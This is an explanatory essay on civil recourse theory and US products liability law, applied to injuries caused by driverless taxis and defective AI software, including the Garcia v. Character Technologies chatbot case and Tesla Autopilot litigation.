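# Civil recourse theory and products liability for defective AI systems and autonomous vehicles

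## What civil recourse theory claims and what makes a product defective

A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi in the United States usually has to bring a tort claim to seek compensation from a company. A tort is a legal wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue the wrongdoer. If a product caused the injury, the claim may fall under products liability, the branch of tort law that determines when makers and sellers must pay for harm their products cause. Courts developed these rules long before self-driving cars existed, in disputes over coaches, bottles, power tools and ordinary cars.

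Scholars disagree about the purpose of tort law. Civil recourse theory, which John Goldberg of Harvard and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham have developed since the late 1990s, holds that tort law defines injurious wrongs and empowers victims to obtain redress from those who wronged them. Deterrence-oriented accounts judge liability rules mainly by whether they reduce injuries at a justifiable cost. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, has asked whether liability rules for driverless cars meet that test.

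Such cars are now common enough for the dispute to matter in practice. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, August 2026) reported that the company's robotaxis had reached 15 American cities. A pedestrian hit by one of these cars must show that each element of a tort is more probable than not (*Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In a negligence claim, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. In a strict products liability claim, she must show that a commercial seller's product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the seller was careless.

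She also has to choose a defendant. With an ordinary car, the driver is the obvious choice. Here the candidates include the company that runs the taxi service, the vehicle's manufacturer and the developer of the driving software, and one firm may have several of these roles. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a similar choice, reporting that a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot struck him plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company.

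### Duty, injury and the power to sue

Civil recourse theory starts from a duty that one person owes to others. In *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2021) describe each tort as a directive not to injure people in a certain way, paired with those people's right not to be injured that way. A driver's duty of care, for example, is owed to passengers, cyclists, pedestrians and anyone else whom careless driving would endanger, not to the state or to the public as a whole. They often cite the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1928 that an injured person must sue over a wrong done to herself and cannot rely on the breach of a duty owed to someone else.

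A breach of the duty supports a claim only if it injures someone to whom the duty is owed. In late August 2026 a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk, and her father says a Waymo taxi stopped within 13 feet of her (Maxwell 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Waymo maintains that the car would not have hit her. If we apply Goldberg and Zipursky's account to these facts, the girl has no negligence or products liability claim against the company for the near miss, however badly the software performed, because the car did not injure her. (Tort law does protect against some psychiatric injuries, so a parent who became ill from the shock might have a claim.) A regulator concerned only with risk would still have good reason to act on the near miss.

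A person who suffers such a wrong gains the legal power to call on a court to make the wrongdoer answer to her, usually by paying damages. In a passage that *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts* (2021) quotes, Goldberg and Zipursky's *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020) states the general principle that someone whose legal right another person has violated may enlist the state's aid against the violator. The victim can instead settle, as the great majority of litigants do, or let the matter drop, and no prosecutor will bring the claim in her place. Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that a liberal democracy owes its members law of this kind.

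Civil recourse theory supplies no general test of which injuries count as wrongs. Catherine Sharkey, a tort scholar who reviewed the book, argued that it therefore offers judges little help in areas such as products liability, where in her view they should ask who could have avoided the harm most cheaply. In *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*, Goldberg and Zipursky reply that judges do not need a complete theory of wrongs because they can build on principles already present in decided cases. This is a persuasive description of what common-law judges do, but it makes the theory depend heavily on precedent, and there is less precedent for self-driving cars than for cars with a bad wheel.

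### Repair, deterrence and compensation

Corrective justice theorists share Goldberg and Zipursky's premise that tort law concerns wrongs between two parties, but they think the point of a lawsuit is to enforce the wrongdoer's moral duty to repair the loss. The philosopher John Gardner explained that duty with the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch at noon. Someone who is running late should still turn up at 12:15, because the reasons for keeping the promise remain. Similarly, Gardner thought, the reasons not to injure a person become reasons to repair the injury.

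Goldberg and Zipursky shift the emphasis from the wrongdoer to the victim. *Recognizing Wrongs*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that they stress the plaintiff's power and the defendant's exposure to it, while corrective justice theorists stress the plaintiff's right and the defendant's duty. Suppose the pedestrian never sues. On Gardner's view, the taxi company is failing to perform a duty of repair. On the civil recourse view, the company has wronged her and remains exposed to her demand, but she decides whether to make it.

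Deterrence theories focus on the safety of everyone on the road. Richard Posner, a judge and legal economist, argued that a defendant should pay only if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a better sensor would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million injury over a car's life. The expected saving is $100, so leaving out the sensor would be negligent if it cost $50 but not if it cost $200. Guido Calabresi, another founder of the economic approach, favored making firms bear all the accident costs of their activities, so that they would themselves look for cheaper ways to avoid accidents.

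Posner treated the victim's damages as an incentive to sue. The corrective justice theorist Ernest Weinrib objected that this gives separate reasons for the defendant to pay and the plaintiff to receive, without explaining why this defendant owes this plaintiff anything. Economists answer that two-party lawsuits are useful because they leave enforcement to people with money at stake. That may well explain why a legislature would keep such lawsuits, but it doesn't account for the pedestrian's claim in court that the company wronged her. Goldberg and Zipursky side with Weinrib on this point.

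Compensating people for misfortune is another separate aim. A pedestrian with a broken leg may need money just as badly whether a falling branch or a taxi hit her, but tort law offers her nothing unless somebody wronged her. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. pointed out in 1881 that lawsuits are a very expensive way to deliver compensation. New Zealand has since replaced negligence suits over personal injury with a public insurance scheme. A no-fault fund like this, which pays injured people whether or not anyone wronged them, could cover the pedestrian's medical bills, but it would not give her a way to make the taxi company answer to her.

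### From the mail coach to the defective product

For much of the nineteenth century, a person in the pedestrian's position would have struggled to sue a manufacturer. In *The Myths of Macpherson*, Zipursky and Goldberg (2016) use a handful of cases and texts to trace how this changed.

- *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842) established the privity rule, which limited a supplier's duty of care to the party who had a contract with it. Wright had supplied a mail coach to the English Postmaster General, and the driver, who worked for someone else, could not recover when it overturned.
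- *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) removed that limit in New York. Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people whom its product would probably injure if the manufacturer were careless, whether or not they bought it from the manufacturer.
- *Greenman v. Yuba Power* (1963) allowed people in California to recover in tort for injuries from defective products without proving carelessness or meeting the formal requirements of sales law.
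- Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) spread strict products liability across the United States. The Restatements are influential summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.
- The Restatement (Third) of 1998 set separate standards for different kinds of defect and moved claims about design back toward negligence.

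Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer, and a wheel crumbled about a year later. Buick argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer. Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. New York courts had already allowed claims over a mislabeled poison, a scaffold and a coffee urn, so extending the duty beyond the dealer was a smaller step than its fame suggests. The duty runs to a class of people whom nobody can list in advance but, as Zipursky and Goldberg stress, not to the world at large. A passenger who has never dealt with Buick belongs to that class, and by the same reasoning so does a pedestrian.

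The liability that followed applies only when a product is substandard in some way, so "strict" is a misleading word for it. A cook who cuts a finger on a sound kitchen knife has no claim against the knife maker. Section 402A requires a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", but drops the need to show that the seller failed to take care. Enterprise liability would go further and make a business pay for the injuries its activity causes, with no need to show fault or defect.

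Whether strict products liability rests on wrongdoing is harder to settle, and Goldberg and Zipursky have given different accounts. In 2016 they conceded that Roger Traynor, the judge who wrote *Greenman*, did not base his version on the idea of a wrong. He wanted to spread the cost of injuries, improve deterrence and spare plaintiffs the burden of proving misconduct. Five years later, in *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*, they read his opinions as describing a genuine obligation not to injure people by marketing dangerous products. The earlier reading seems closer to Traynor's stated purposes. If it is right, civil recourse theory fits strict products liability only after some reinterpretation, though the defect requirement makes that easier than it would be for enterprise liability.

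### Three kinds of defect and two tests

Courts recognize three kinds of defect, and Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) give an example of each in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from its intended design, such as a nail in a can of tuna that injures a child's mouth. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, shared by every unit, such as a sharp mechanism under the armrest of a folding lawn chair that cuts off a woman's finger. A warning defect is the lack of a warning needed to make the product reasonably safe, as when a painkiller's maker knows of studies showing a fourfold increase in heart attack risk and tells doctors not to worry.

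The nail in the canned tuna is easy to judge because it departs from the manufacturer's own specification. The lawn chair is harder because every chair matches its blueprint, so a court needs another standard to decide whether the blueprint was good enough. American courts have used two such standards.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For example, a chair that can sever a person's finger when they sit down fails the test. Goldberg and Zipursky trace this test to the law of warranty, under which a seller implicitly promises that goods meet a certain standard. In a 1931 New York case, a grocer was liable on that basis for a pin in a loaf of bread, even though another firm had baked the bread and sealed the wrapper.

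The risk-utility test comes from negligence. A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits when compared with a feasible alternative. The woman with the lawn chair might show that a cheap plastic guard would have saved her finger without making the chair harder to fold. Plaintiffs often have to pay an expert to describe the better design, which is very expensive if the product is complicated.

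States differ on which test to apply. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) the Supreme Court of California let plaintiffs use either, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) it required risk-utility when jurors need expert testimony to decide whether a product is defective. Risk-utility would therefore probably apply to a claim about why driving software misjudged a pedestrian's path. The 1998 Restatement requires risk-utility for design claims generally. Goldberg and Zipursky think a plaintiff should be able to put either test to the jury, since each describes a recognizable wrong.

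Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate the stakes with *Genie Industries v. Matak*, a 2015 Texas case about a worker who fell to his death while using an aerial lift. The Texas Supreme Court accepted that there was evidence of a safer design that would have prevented the death. It still ruled against the claim, because users had reported so few accidents that a jury could not find the lift unreasonably dangerous. Goldberg and Zipursky object that the court made the plaintiff satisfy a demanding requirement from each tradition. They do not apply the case to driverless cars, but its reasoning would help the maker of a car that seldom crashes, even against a victim who could point to a safer design.

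A plaintiff who cannot prove a defect may still have a products liability claim in the broad sense of the term, which covers any tort claim over a product injury, including negligence and fraud. The narrow sense covers only the defect claim that emerged in the 1960s. Goldberg and Zipursky add breach of warranty, which has roots in contract, to the broad sense. Their 2010 article defends products liability in that sense because the critics they were answering had questioned even ordinary negligence claims against makers of widely sold products.

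The pedestrian's lawyer would probably plead several claims at once, perhaps including a design defect claim against the manufacturer and a negligence claim against the taxi operator for keeping its cars on the road after learning of a fault. If a court decided that driving software is not a product, a defect claim against its developer would likely fail, but a negligence claim against the developer could still go ahead.

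## Why Goldberg and Zipursky call the case for products liability easy

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) estimated that Americans filed about 79,000 products liability cases in 2006. They concluded that, for many products, such lawsuits are probably not worth their cost. Goldberg and Zipursky responded with *The Easy Case*. Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, published in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*.

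### The economists' doubts

Polinsky and Shavell consider three possible benefits of liability: safer products, prices that lead buyers to take account of risks they would otherwise misjudge, and compensation for victims. They count only what liability adds to what other institutions already do, and they think it often adds little for widely sold products such as cars and drugs.

Firms already have reason to avoid hurting their customers. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and Audi's American sales fell 69% after reports of cars accelerating suddenly. Journalists and regulators also watch popular products more closely than a space heater that a local firm sells in small numbers. These examples show that bad publicity can be very costly, but not that it closely matches how dangerous a product is. Someone had tampered with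 the Tylenol capsules, and a US study later attributed the Audi incidents to the drivers.

Insurance already compensates many victims. Polinsky and Shavell report that about 85% of Americans had health insurance and 78% of families had life insurance. Lawsuits add to this compensation at great expense, since for every dollar that victims receive, the two sides spend roughly another dollar on legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell compare this to a cash machine that charges $100 for each $100 withdrawal. Liability also raises prices, which can discourage people from buying products that would benefit them. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that more than a million children missed a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus because litigation had made it more expensive.

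Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill. A company loses few sales when it injures people who never buy from it, so liability matters more for safety in those cases. Their reasoning, though not about driverless cars, implies a stronger case for making a robotaxi company liable to pedestrians than to its own passengers.

### What the safety studies compared

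The economists' evidence on safety came mainly from studies of private aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines. None found that the growth of products liability litigation had measurably reduced accidents.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that these studies compared strict products liability with negligence. None of them examined what would happen if injured buyers could not sue at all. If courts applied the economists' argument to toasters, a woman whose toaster caught fire would have no claim even if she could prove that the manufacturer had recklessly ignored the danger.

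Polinsky and Shavell reply that if negligence law had pushed firms to take the precautions that courts can easily check, strict liability should have pushed them to take the ones that courts can't easily check, such as cooling soft drink bottles at a rate that prevents later cracks. Accidents would then have fallen. The studies found no fall, so they doubt that negligence law had much effect either.

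This argument is ingenious, but it works only if the extra precautions would have reduced accidents enough to show up in the statistics, and if strict liability required much more of firms than negligence had. Many scholars think that design and warning claims stayed close to negligence in practice. If so, the new doctrine should have changed little. The economists can still point out that lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s with no visible effect on safety.

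The two sides also read the main study of cars differently. John Graham found no statistical link between liability and lower death rates from 1950 to 1988. He also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that liability had often contributed to improvements but had never been necessary for one. Goldberg and Zipursky stressed the contribution, and Polinsky and Shavell accused them of leaving out the statistical result. Graham himself thought any benefit was "too small and subtle to be detected". This suggests that lawsuits added little to car safety in those years beyond what regulation and market pressure achieved.

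Goldberg and Zipursky argue that even if liability added nothing to regulation and markets, this would show only that society has two safeguards where one might do, not which one to drop. Regulators have limited budgets and depend on companies for information, and markets can react late. Defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits may also uncover the facts that alarm buyers and prompt regulators to act, so regulation and markets might work less well without lawsuits.

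Polinsky and Shavell answer that analysts who evaluate one policy normally hold the others fixed, and that if regulation could change, the right comparison would be with better regulation rather than none. Holding regulation fixed is a fair way to estimate what lawsuits add today, but it doesn't explain why lawsuits should be eliminated rather than some of the regulation.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises a different worry, that if courts treat new kinds of risk more harshly than familiar ones, liability may discourage products that are safer overall than the ones they would replace.

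### What a settlement is worth to Jones

Goldberg and Zipursky test the economists' claim about insurance with an imaginary driver called Jones, who breaks his shoulder in a crash caused by defective brakes. He has $35,000 in medical bills and property damage, of which insurance pays $30,000, and loses $65,000 in income, which no policy covers. That leaves $70,000 of his $100,000 loss uninsured.

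Jones quickly settles with the carmaker for $60,000. His lawyer takes $20,000, and his insurer takes $10,000 through subrogation, its right to recover some of what it has paid from his damages. Jones keeps $30,000 and is still $40,000 short. A verdict for the full $100,000 might not help him much more if it took three years. He would keep $47,000, but the value of his uninsured losses would have grown to $92,000.

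Jones recovers less than half of his uninsured loss, but $30,000 may still matter a great deal to someone in his position. The economists argue that money from a lawsuit is worth less to a victim than money from insurance, because insurance pays first and meets the most urgent needs. In one of their calculations, lawsuit money is worth half as much. They also expect insurance to cover most people's losses after an accident. But nearly all of Jones's uninsured loss is lost income. The economists accept that disability insurance usually replaces only about 60% of income, and by their figures up to two-thirds of workers may have had no disability insurance.

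The two sides also disagree about damages for pain and suffering. Few people choose to insure themselves against pain, so Polinsky and Shavell think buyers pay for cover they don't want. In their example, the price of a product rises by $1,000 to pay for cover that the buyer values at about $634. Goldberg and Zipursky answer that in a settlement, a claim for pain often makes up for financial losses. If Jones could also claim $100,000 for pain, he might settle for $100,000 and keep $57,000, which is still $13,000 less than his uninsured financial loss. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this can happen but doubt it often matters. Neither side shows how many real victims are in Jones's position.

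The example is a good answer to the claim that lawsuits add little to insurance, but a weaker one to the complaint about expense, because Jones's lawyer took a third of the settlement and the carmaker also had to pay lawyers. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that other schemes might compensate people more cheaply, so they need a reason to value lawsuits that does not depend on the money.

### The case for letting victims sue

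Goldberg and Zipursky start from the premise that a manufacturer has a responsibility not to injure people by selling dangerously defective products. A manufacturer that breaches that responsibility has wronged the people it injures. They give several reasons why injured people should be able to respond through the courts.

The first is accountability to the victim. The child who bites on a nail in her tuna sandwich has no contract with anyone, because her grandfather bought the can. A lawsuit would make the manufacturer answer to her, which neither shoppers switching brands nor a regulator imposing a fine or ordering a recall would do.

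Tort law also gives victims a power that ordinary politics does not. In the third example, the painkiller's manufacturer fought the Food and Drug Administration's efforts to require a warning, and distorted or concealed some of the data it gave the agency. The man who had a heart attack can vote and petition, but he can't make an agency put his interests first, and he may not take matters into his own hands. Tort law at least lets him demand that a court decide whether the company wronged him.

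This power belongs to individuals and companies on broadly equal terms. The woman who loses a finger can hold a large lawn chair company to account, just as the company could sue her if she wrongfully damaged its property. Goldberg and Zipursky consider "Robin Hood" verdicts, which move money from rich to poor, a defect of the system. They admit that wealth affects how the system works in practice.

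Finally, people generally expect one another to take responsibility for the harm they do, so an exemption for manufacturers of widely sold goods would need a special justification. It would also produce odd results, because a man burned when his custom-made suit caught fire could sue, but a man with the same burns from a department-store suit of the same fabric could not. The number of suits sold has no bearing on whether the manufacturer wronged the injured man, though it may affect how closely the press watches the manufacturer.

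Goldberg and Zipursky insist that these benefits belong in a cost-benefit analysis. Polinsky and Shavell left fairness out of theirs, as economists usually do, but conceded that people may value it and that a full account of welfare should in principle include it. Their analysis is therefore incomplete, though Goldberg and Zipursky do not say how much weight these benefits should get.

Goldberg and Zipursky call the case easy only for liability that rests on a defect, and they doubt several arguments for going further. They find little evidence that putting liability on whoever is well placed to prevent an injury, as some scholars propose, would add much deterrence. Others favor stricter liability as a way to compensate more people, but lawsuits are expensive. On enterprise liability, Goldberg and Zipursky understand why economists suspect that, without even a "whiff of manufacturer fault",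 the average consumer would prefer cheaper products and first-party insurance, which covers their own losses.

Goldberg and Zipursky think that every kind of defect carries a whiff of fault in some sense, since a manufacturer that sells a can with a nail in it has let a bad unit reach the market. But the manufacturer would be liable even if it had inspected its cans with great care. "Fault" here seems to mean little more than selling something substandard, which puts this liability closer to liability without fault than the word suggests.

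### Costs, companies and insurers

Polinsky and Shavell complain that Goldberg and Zipursky misrepresented their position, which was that liability is "often unwarranted," not that it should be abolished for all widely sold products. The complaint is correct, and Goldberg and Zipursky overstate the economists' position in several places. The best reply is that the complaint concerns which products would be exempt from liability, not which claims would be barred. Polinsky and Shavell did suggest that legislatures might eliminate liability for certain widely sold products, and for those products even a buyer who could prove carelessness might have no claim.

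The charge that Goldberg and Zipursky ignored costs is harder to answer. They admit that products liability is expensive, and they discuss the costs of abolishing it, such as tighter regulation and more insurance. They say that its problems call for specific reforms. But they never weigh its legal costs against its benefits, and a case can't be easy on cost-benefit terms without counting the main cost. They could instead rely on their later argument that a liberal democracy owes its members this kind of law. That might justify an expensive system, but it wouldn't settle how much expense is too much.

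Another objection is that a company may be incapable of moral wrongdoing. Polinsky and Shavell note that philosophers disagree about this, and that if only employees can do wrong, justice would require penalizing the guilty employees rather than the firm. "The Easy Case" does not address this objection, but civil recourse theory suggests a reply. A tort is the breach of a legal duty, and courts have placed such a duty on manufacturers since *MacPherson*. Perhaps no single employee was to blame for the sharp hinge on the lawn chair. If only employees could be liable, the woman might have nobody to sue, even though the company designed the chair and profited from selling it. This reply fits less well with Goldberg and Zipursky's appeal to everyday ideas of responsibility, which people developed mainly to apply to one another rather than to companies.

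*What is a Tort?* (2026) goes further and denies that defendants must have wronged the people they compensate. In its example, a factory owner's pollution carelessly endangers local residents and also damages a neighbor's land. The owner had excellent but misleading evidence that this neighbor had agreed to the pollution. The article argues that the owner did not treat the neighbor carelessly but must still pay, because he is morally responsible for infringing the neighbor's rights. In the tuna case, the same reasoning would let the child recover from a careful manufacturer without showing that it mistreated her. This may explain strict liability more naturally than a stretched idea of fault does, but it gives up the premise that the manufacturer wronged her.

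Polinsky and Shavell think insurance makes the result less just, because an insured manufacturer doesn't pay the damages directly and some of the money may go to the victim's insurer, as $10,000 of Jones's settlement did. On the civil recourse view, however, the main point is that Jones can demand redress and the carmaker must respond. He still has that power if an insurer pays, just as a creditor has still been paid if the debtor's relative supplies the money. This reply is weaker on the manufacturer's accountability, because if an insurer hires the lawyers, negotiates and pays, the people who approved the brakes may hardly notice the claim.

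### Sharkey's challenge

All these replies assume that we can tell when a manufacturer has wronged somebody. The sharpest challenge on this point came from Sharkey (2021), in *Modern Tort Law*. She concluded that "none of the conceptions of wrongs" in *Recognizing Wrongs* "ultimately delivers", least of all in products liability. Her own test is who could have avoided the harm most cheaply. It is named after the "cheapest cost avoider", a phrase Calabresi coined in the 1960s.

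Sharkey also found a "fatal concession" in the book. Goldberg and Zipursky do not rule out in advance that every tort could be the same wrong, a failure to take precautions that are worth their cost. If that were so, their theory would be no different from the economic one. In *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*, they reply that they left the possibility open on purpose. They reject the economic account because it fits poorly with the concepts and rules that courts use, and they don't think philosophy alone could settle the question.

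Calabresi and Smith (2022), in *On Tort Law's Dualisms*, think that each side misses something. Courts deciding individual cases mostly deal with wrongs and redress, while the structure of tort law also serves society's need to prevent harm. In their view, ideas about what counts as a wrong usually grow out of that need. But what a society regards as cheap or costly depends on its values, and existing ideas about wrongs can shape those values. This division is plausible, though a judge facing a new kind of product has to consider both the individual case and the structure of tort law.

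Goldberg and Zipursky are less conciliatory. They argue that Sharkey's test would presumably make manufacturers liable for most ordinary product injuries, perhaps even without a defect, and courts have never gone that far. They also say the test often gives no clear answer, and they use Sharkey's leading example to argue against it.

In that case, *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, sailors became ill from asbestos on Navy ships. The defendants had made equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, but other companies had supplied the asbestos. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the equipment manufacturers could be liable, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2019). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that such a manufacturer will "often" be better placed to warn than the parts supplier. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, also used economic reasoning but reached the opposite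 conclusion. Sharkey praised both justices for asking the right question, but according to *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*, neither did the work needed to answer it.

Goldberg and Zipursky would begin with the kind of wrong the sailors alleged, which was negligence. The sailors complained that the manufacturers told users to add insulation without warning them about asbestos. A strict liability claim would look weak, because another company's product caused the illness. Goldberg and Zipursky compare the manufacturers to a doctor who recommends a diet alongside a prescription and overlooks the patient's food allergy. The doctor has a duty to warn the patient despite not having sold the food.

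The comparison makes sense of the claim and shows that the theory can help a judge frame a products case, but the theory does not decide this one. Goldberg and Zipursky call it an "interesting and difficult question" whether the court had sufficient reason to extend negligence law so far. They find Kavanaugh's limits on the new duty plausible and his explanation inadequate, but do not say who should have won. Sharkey therefore goes too far in charging that the theory offers nothing in products cases, but her doubt about how much it helps in a new one still stands.

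## Whether a defective AI system or a driverless car crash wrongs the person injured

"The Easy Case" does not discuss AI systems or driverless cars, and a search found no later work by Goldberg or Zipursky on either subject. The taxi examples below extend what Goldberg and Zipursky wrote about tuna cans and lawn chairs, and they might not accept every step.

### Software as a product

A strict products liability claim requires a product. American courts have usually limited that term to tangible goods and treated software and apps as services or information, according to the lawyers Berbari and Laws. This is rarely a problem for a pedestrian who sues a carmaker, because the software is part of the car, but it matters if she sues a separate firm that sold only the software.

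A federal court in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company's app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate parents, girlfriends or television characters. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that a 14-year-old boy sent the chatbots messages about suicide before he killed himself. His mother sued in October 2024, alleging that the app's design was defective. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, the company responded that products liability does not apply to services or intangible ideas.

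In May 2025 the court let the design claim proceed. It treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in the app's design rather than in what the chatbots expressed, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). The mother could therefore sue over the app's failure to check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective.

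The court's distinction may be hard to maintain for a chatbot, because its design largely determines what it says. The distinction is easier to apply to driving software, since steering and braking express nothing. Goldberg and Zipursky's argument also gives no obvious reason to treat a dangerous program differently from a dangerous hinge.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It also lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

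The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under US federal law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the act would also extend liability to businesses that deploy an AI system and substantially alter or misuse it.

### One crash with four possible causes

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Whether anyone breached a duty to her depends on why the car didn't stop.

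Perhaps a sensor left the factory with a loose connection and failed to detect her. This is a manufacturing defect, like the nail in the tuna can, and on Goldberg and Zipursky's view the companies that sold the defective product wronged her. She could sue both the sensor's supplier and the car's manufacturer, since each sold a product with the defect.

The taxi company is harder to hold liable, because strict products liability applies to commercial sellers, and a firm that builds cars for its own fleet may never sell one. Courts have extended the rule to companies that rent out vehicles, and they might extend it to taxi companies too. If they don't, she would have to prove that the company was careless. If the wrong is selling a defective product, it is unclear why a company should escape strict liability by keeping the car and selling rides, when the danger to pedestrians is the same.

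Alternatively, the engineers may have specified that the car must keep track of anyone who walks behind a parked van, but a programming error makes it lose track of the pedestrian. The error looks like a design defect because every car in the fleet has it, but it also looks like a manufacturing defect because the code departs from what the engineers intended.

A similar question arose in a lawsuit over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs argued that mistakes in developing AI software could count as manufacturing defects. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected the claim in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) because nothing suggested that the car's software departed from Tesla's intended design. She also described a manufacturing defect as a fault in a particular unit rather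 than in a whole product line. The taxi's programming error departs from the intended design but affects the whole line, so her ruling does not settle how to classify it. Geistfeld argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that the current definition of a manufacturing defect fits AI software poorly.

The pedestrian should have a good claim under either label. If she has to show that a better design was feasible, she can point to the one the engineers specified.

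Her case is stronger still if the company had known for months that its cars lost track of people behind vans, and neither fixed the fault nor warned anyone. The company would then have failed to take reasonable care toward the people its cars passed, and may have been reckless. Bloom noted that Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue over a failure to warn a product's user. But a taxi passenger could do little with a warning, so the pedestrian's better complaint is that the company kept running the cars.

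The hardest case involves no bad part, programming error or known fault. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian carrying a tall mirror at dusk because its vision model mistakes the reflection for open road. The model learned to recognize objects from millions of images, and nobody can identify a specific error in how the company built or tested it. The company's fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

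A manufacturing defect claim would probably fail, because the company released the model it meant to release. Under the risk-utility test, she would need to identify a feasible alternative. Her expert could say that more training images of mirrors would have prevented the crash, but an expert could say something similar after almost any rare accident. The fleet's good record would also count against her if a court followed *Genie*. The consumer expectations test is more promising, since people expect a taxi not to drive into someone in plain view, but many courts would not let her rely on it.

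The fleet's record should not settle whether the company wronged her. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients can still be negligent toward the next one. If an attentive driver would have seen her, she would have had a claim against a human driver who hit her, and it seems odd for her to lose that claim because the company replaced the driver with software. *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman 2020) cites Jeffrey Gurney's proposal to apply the standard of a reasonable driver to automated vehicles. Under that standard, she could show a breach only if a careful person would have avoided the crash.

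It would also leave open who should answer for the driving. In an article from USC Gould School of Law, the tort theorist Gregory Keating names the owner, the manufacturer and the software developer as candidates. He also discusses a model, based on English proposals, that would make the car's insurer responsible.

### Whether anyone wronged the pedestrian with the mirror

Huberman explains that driverless car crashes are difficult for corrective justice theorists because, when a machine learns dangerous behavior, the injury may not be traceable to a wrongful act by any designer, manufacturer or user. Nobody then has a duty to repair the loss, and the victim bears it.

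Part of the difficulty is foreseeability, which depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the risk. Huberman compares two British cases. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate*, workers left a manhole open and unattended, children dropped a lamp into it, and an explosion burned the children. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not. In *Doughty v. Turner*, a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, and an explosion burned a worker. The claim failed because the court described the foreseeable risk more narrowly, as burns from splashing.

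*Hughes* would help the pedestrian, because the taxi company could foresee that one of its cars would eventually fail to recognize somebody, even if it never thought of mirrors. But Huberman points out that a foreseeable injury is not enough if putting the machine into use did not create an unreasonable risk. Breach therefore seems a bigger obstacle for the pedestrian than foreseeability.

Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, draws on civil recourse theory to argue that a patient injured by medical AI has no tort claim unless a physician or another responsible party breached a duty to her. Sie thinks strict enterprise liability would be inconsistent with the principles of tort law, and would instead compensate patients through a no-fault fund modeled on the federal vaccine injury program. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian might deserve compensation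 but would have no right to sue.

This follows from the 2010 article only if the vision model is not defective, because Goldberg and Zipursky treat the sale of a defective product as a breach in itself. A jury applying the consumer expectations test might find a taxi defective if it drives into a visible pedestrian, or might decide that no reasonable person expects it to recognize everything. Their theory gives her a better chance of reaching trial than Sie's conclusion suggests, but she could still lose.

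Sie adds that fear of liability should not deter companies from developing medical AI. This may be a good reason for a legislature to create a fund, but it is harder to reconcile with Sie's objection to scholars who treat tort law as a regulatory tool.

Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, argues that the company wronged the pedestrian. Tilley thinks tort law expects people to look after those around them by noticing them, understanding the situation and adjusting in time to avoid hurting them. A company that hands this work to a machine gives up the ability to provide human care, which is a wrong even if the machine is efficient and seldom hurts anyone. The company should therefore be strictly liable for the resulting injuries. Tilley would keep a negligence rule for technology that only assists a driver, because the driver can still exercise care.

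The theory explains why a good safety record might not answer the pedestrian's complaint. It also explains older cases that held companies liable for blasting damage even though they had taken reasonable care. But it implies that a company wrongs her by replacing a tired taxi driver with software that is less likely to hit her, and many people would regard that as taking better care of her. Automatic elevators might also be wrongful under the theory, although Tilley treats community acceptance as a limit. If acceptance excuses elevators, it may eventually excuse driverless taxis too.

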